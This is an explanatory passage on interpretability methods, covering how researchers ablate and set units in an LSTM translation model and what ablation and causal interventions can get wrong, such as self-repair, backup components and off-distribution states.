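To test the ranking, the researchers let the encoder read each sentence, set some of its 500 top-layer units to zero, and then ran the decoder. They measured the effect with the BLEU score, which rates a translation's overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the 50 highest-ranked units lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the 50 lowest-ranked units lowered it by only 2 or 3. Because the units were zeroed after the encoder had finished, this tests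 whether the decoder needs them, but not whether the encoder needed them while reading. Keeping a unit at zero from the first word onwards would test both.

Many top units tracked something simple, such as a word's position in the sentence, which explained 92% of the variation in one unit. Others marked parentheses or verb tense. One responded to numbers only at the start of a sentence, as in numbered lists, a pattern few researchers would have thought to probe for.

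The researchers also set units to chosen values to see whether the translation changed as their readings implied. Changing one tense unit turned past verbs into present ones in 67% of cases, and present into past in 49%. Number and gender were harder to control, with success rates of at most 37% and 21% even when they changed five units. They suspect that these properties are spread across more units. A specific change, such as a switch of tense, is stronger evidence for a reading than a drop in BLEU, because almost any damage can make a translation worse.

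### What ablation can get wrong

An ablation can make a unit look less important than it is if other parts of the network make up for the loss. Researchers have often seen this in transformers and call it self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it happens without any adaptation, because some components already reduce the effect of the one under study in proportion to its signal, and stop doing so when the signal is removed. For example, if a unit adds 10 to the score of the right answer and another component subtracts 3 in response, removing the unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 7.

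The study tested this on four transformers that judged statements true or false. Of the 81 components measured, 68 responded roughly linearly to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. Measurements at three doses also predicted the response at doses in between. This pattern would not fit well with a component that switched on only after damage. The study covers a single task, but the same procedure would work on an LSTM, where setting a unit to several values is as easy as setting it to zero.

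Backup components cause a related problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them by removing the main components first and then checking which other components have become important. For the LSTM, that would mean repeating all the single-unit ablations with units 776 and 988 already set to zero.

Changing a state may also produce one that the network never reaches on its own, and the network's behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Swapping in a value that is natural for a unit can therefore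 still produce an unnatural combination.

Changing a state can falsely confirm a reading. Grant and colleagues built a small network that separates class A from class B, and shifted a B state by the average difference between the classes. The network's answer changed to A, which seemed to confirm the reading. But in one of the two cases, it changed only because the shift activated a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. Other interventions have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing an intervention in several contexts and reporting how far it moves the state.

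*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, automates part of this check. It measures how far a changed state lies from the average natural one, adjusting for how much the units normally vary and which ones vary together, and flags distances above 2. That threshold suits a single unit but is too low for a whole state, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of units. If the activations of 650 units followed a normal distribution, a typical natural state would be about 25 from the average. A better threshold would come from natural states that were not used to fit the average. In a recurrent network, the check should also be repeated at later steps, because the changed state feeds into every state that follows.
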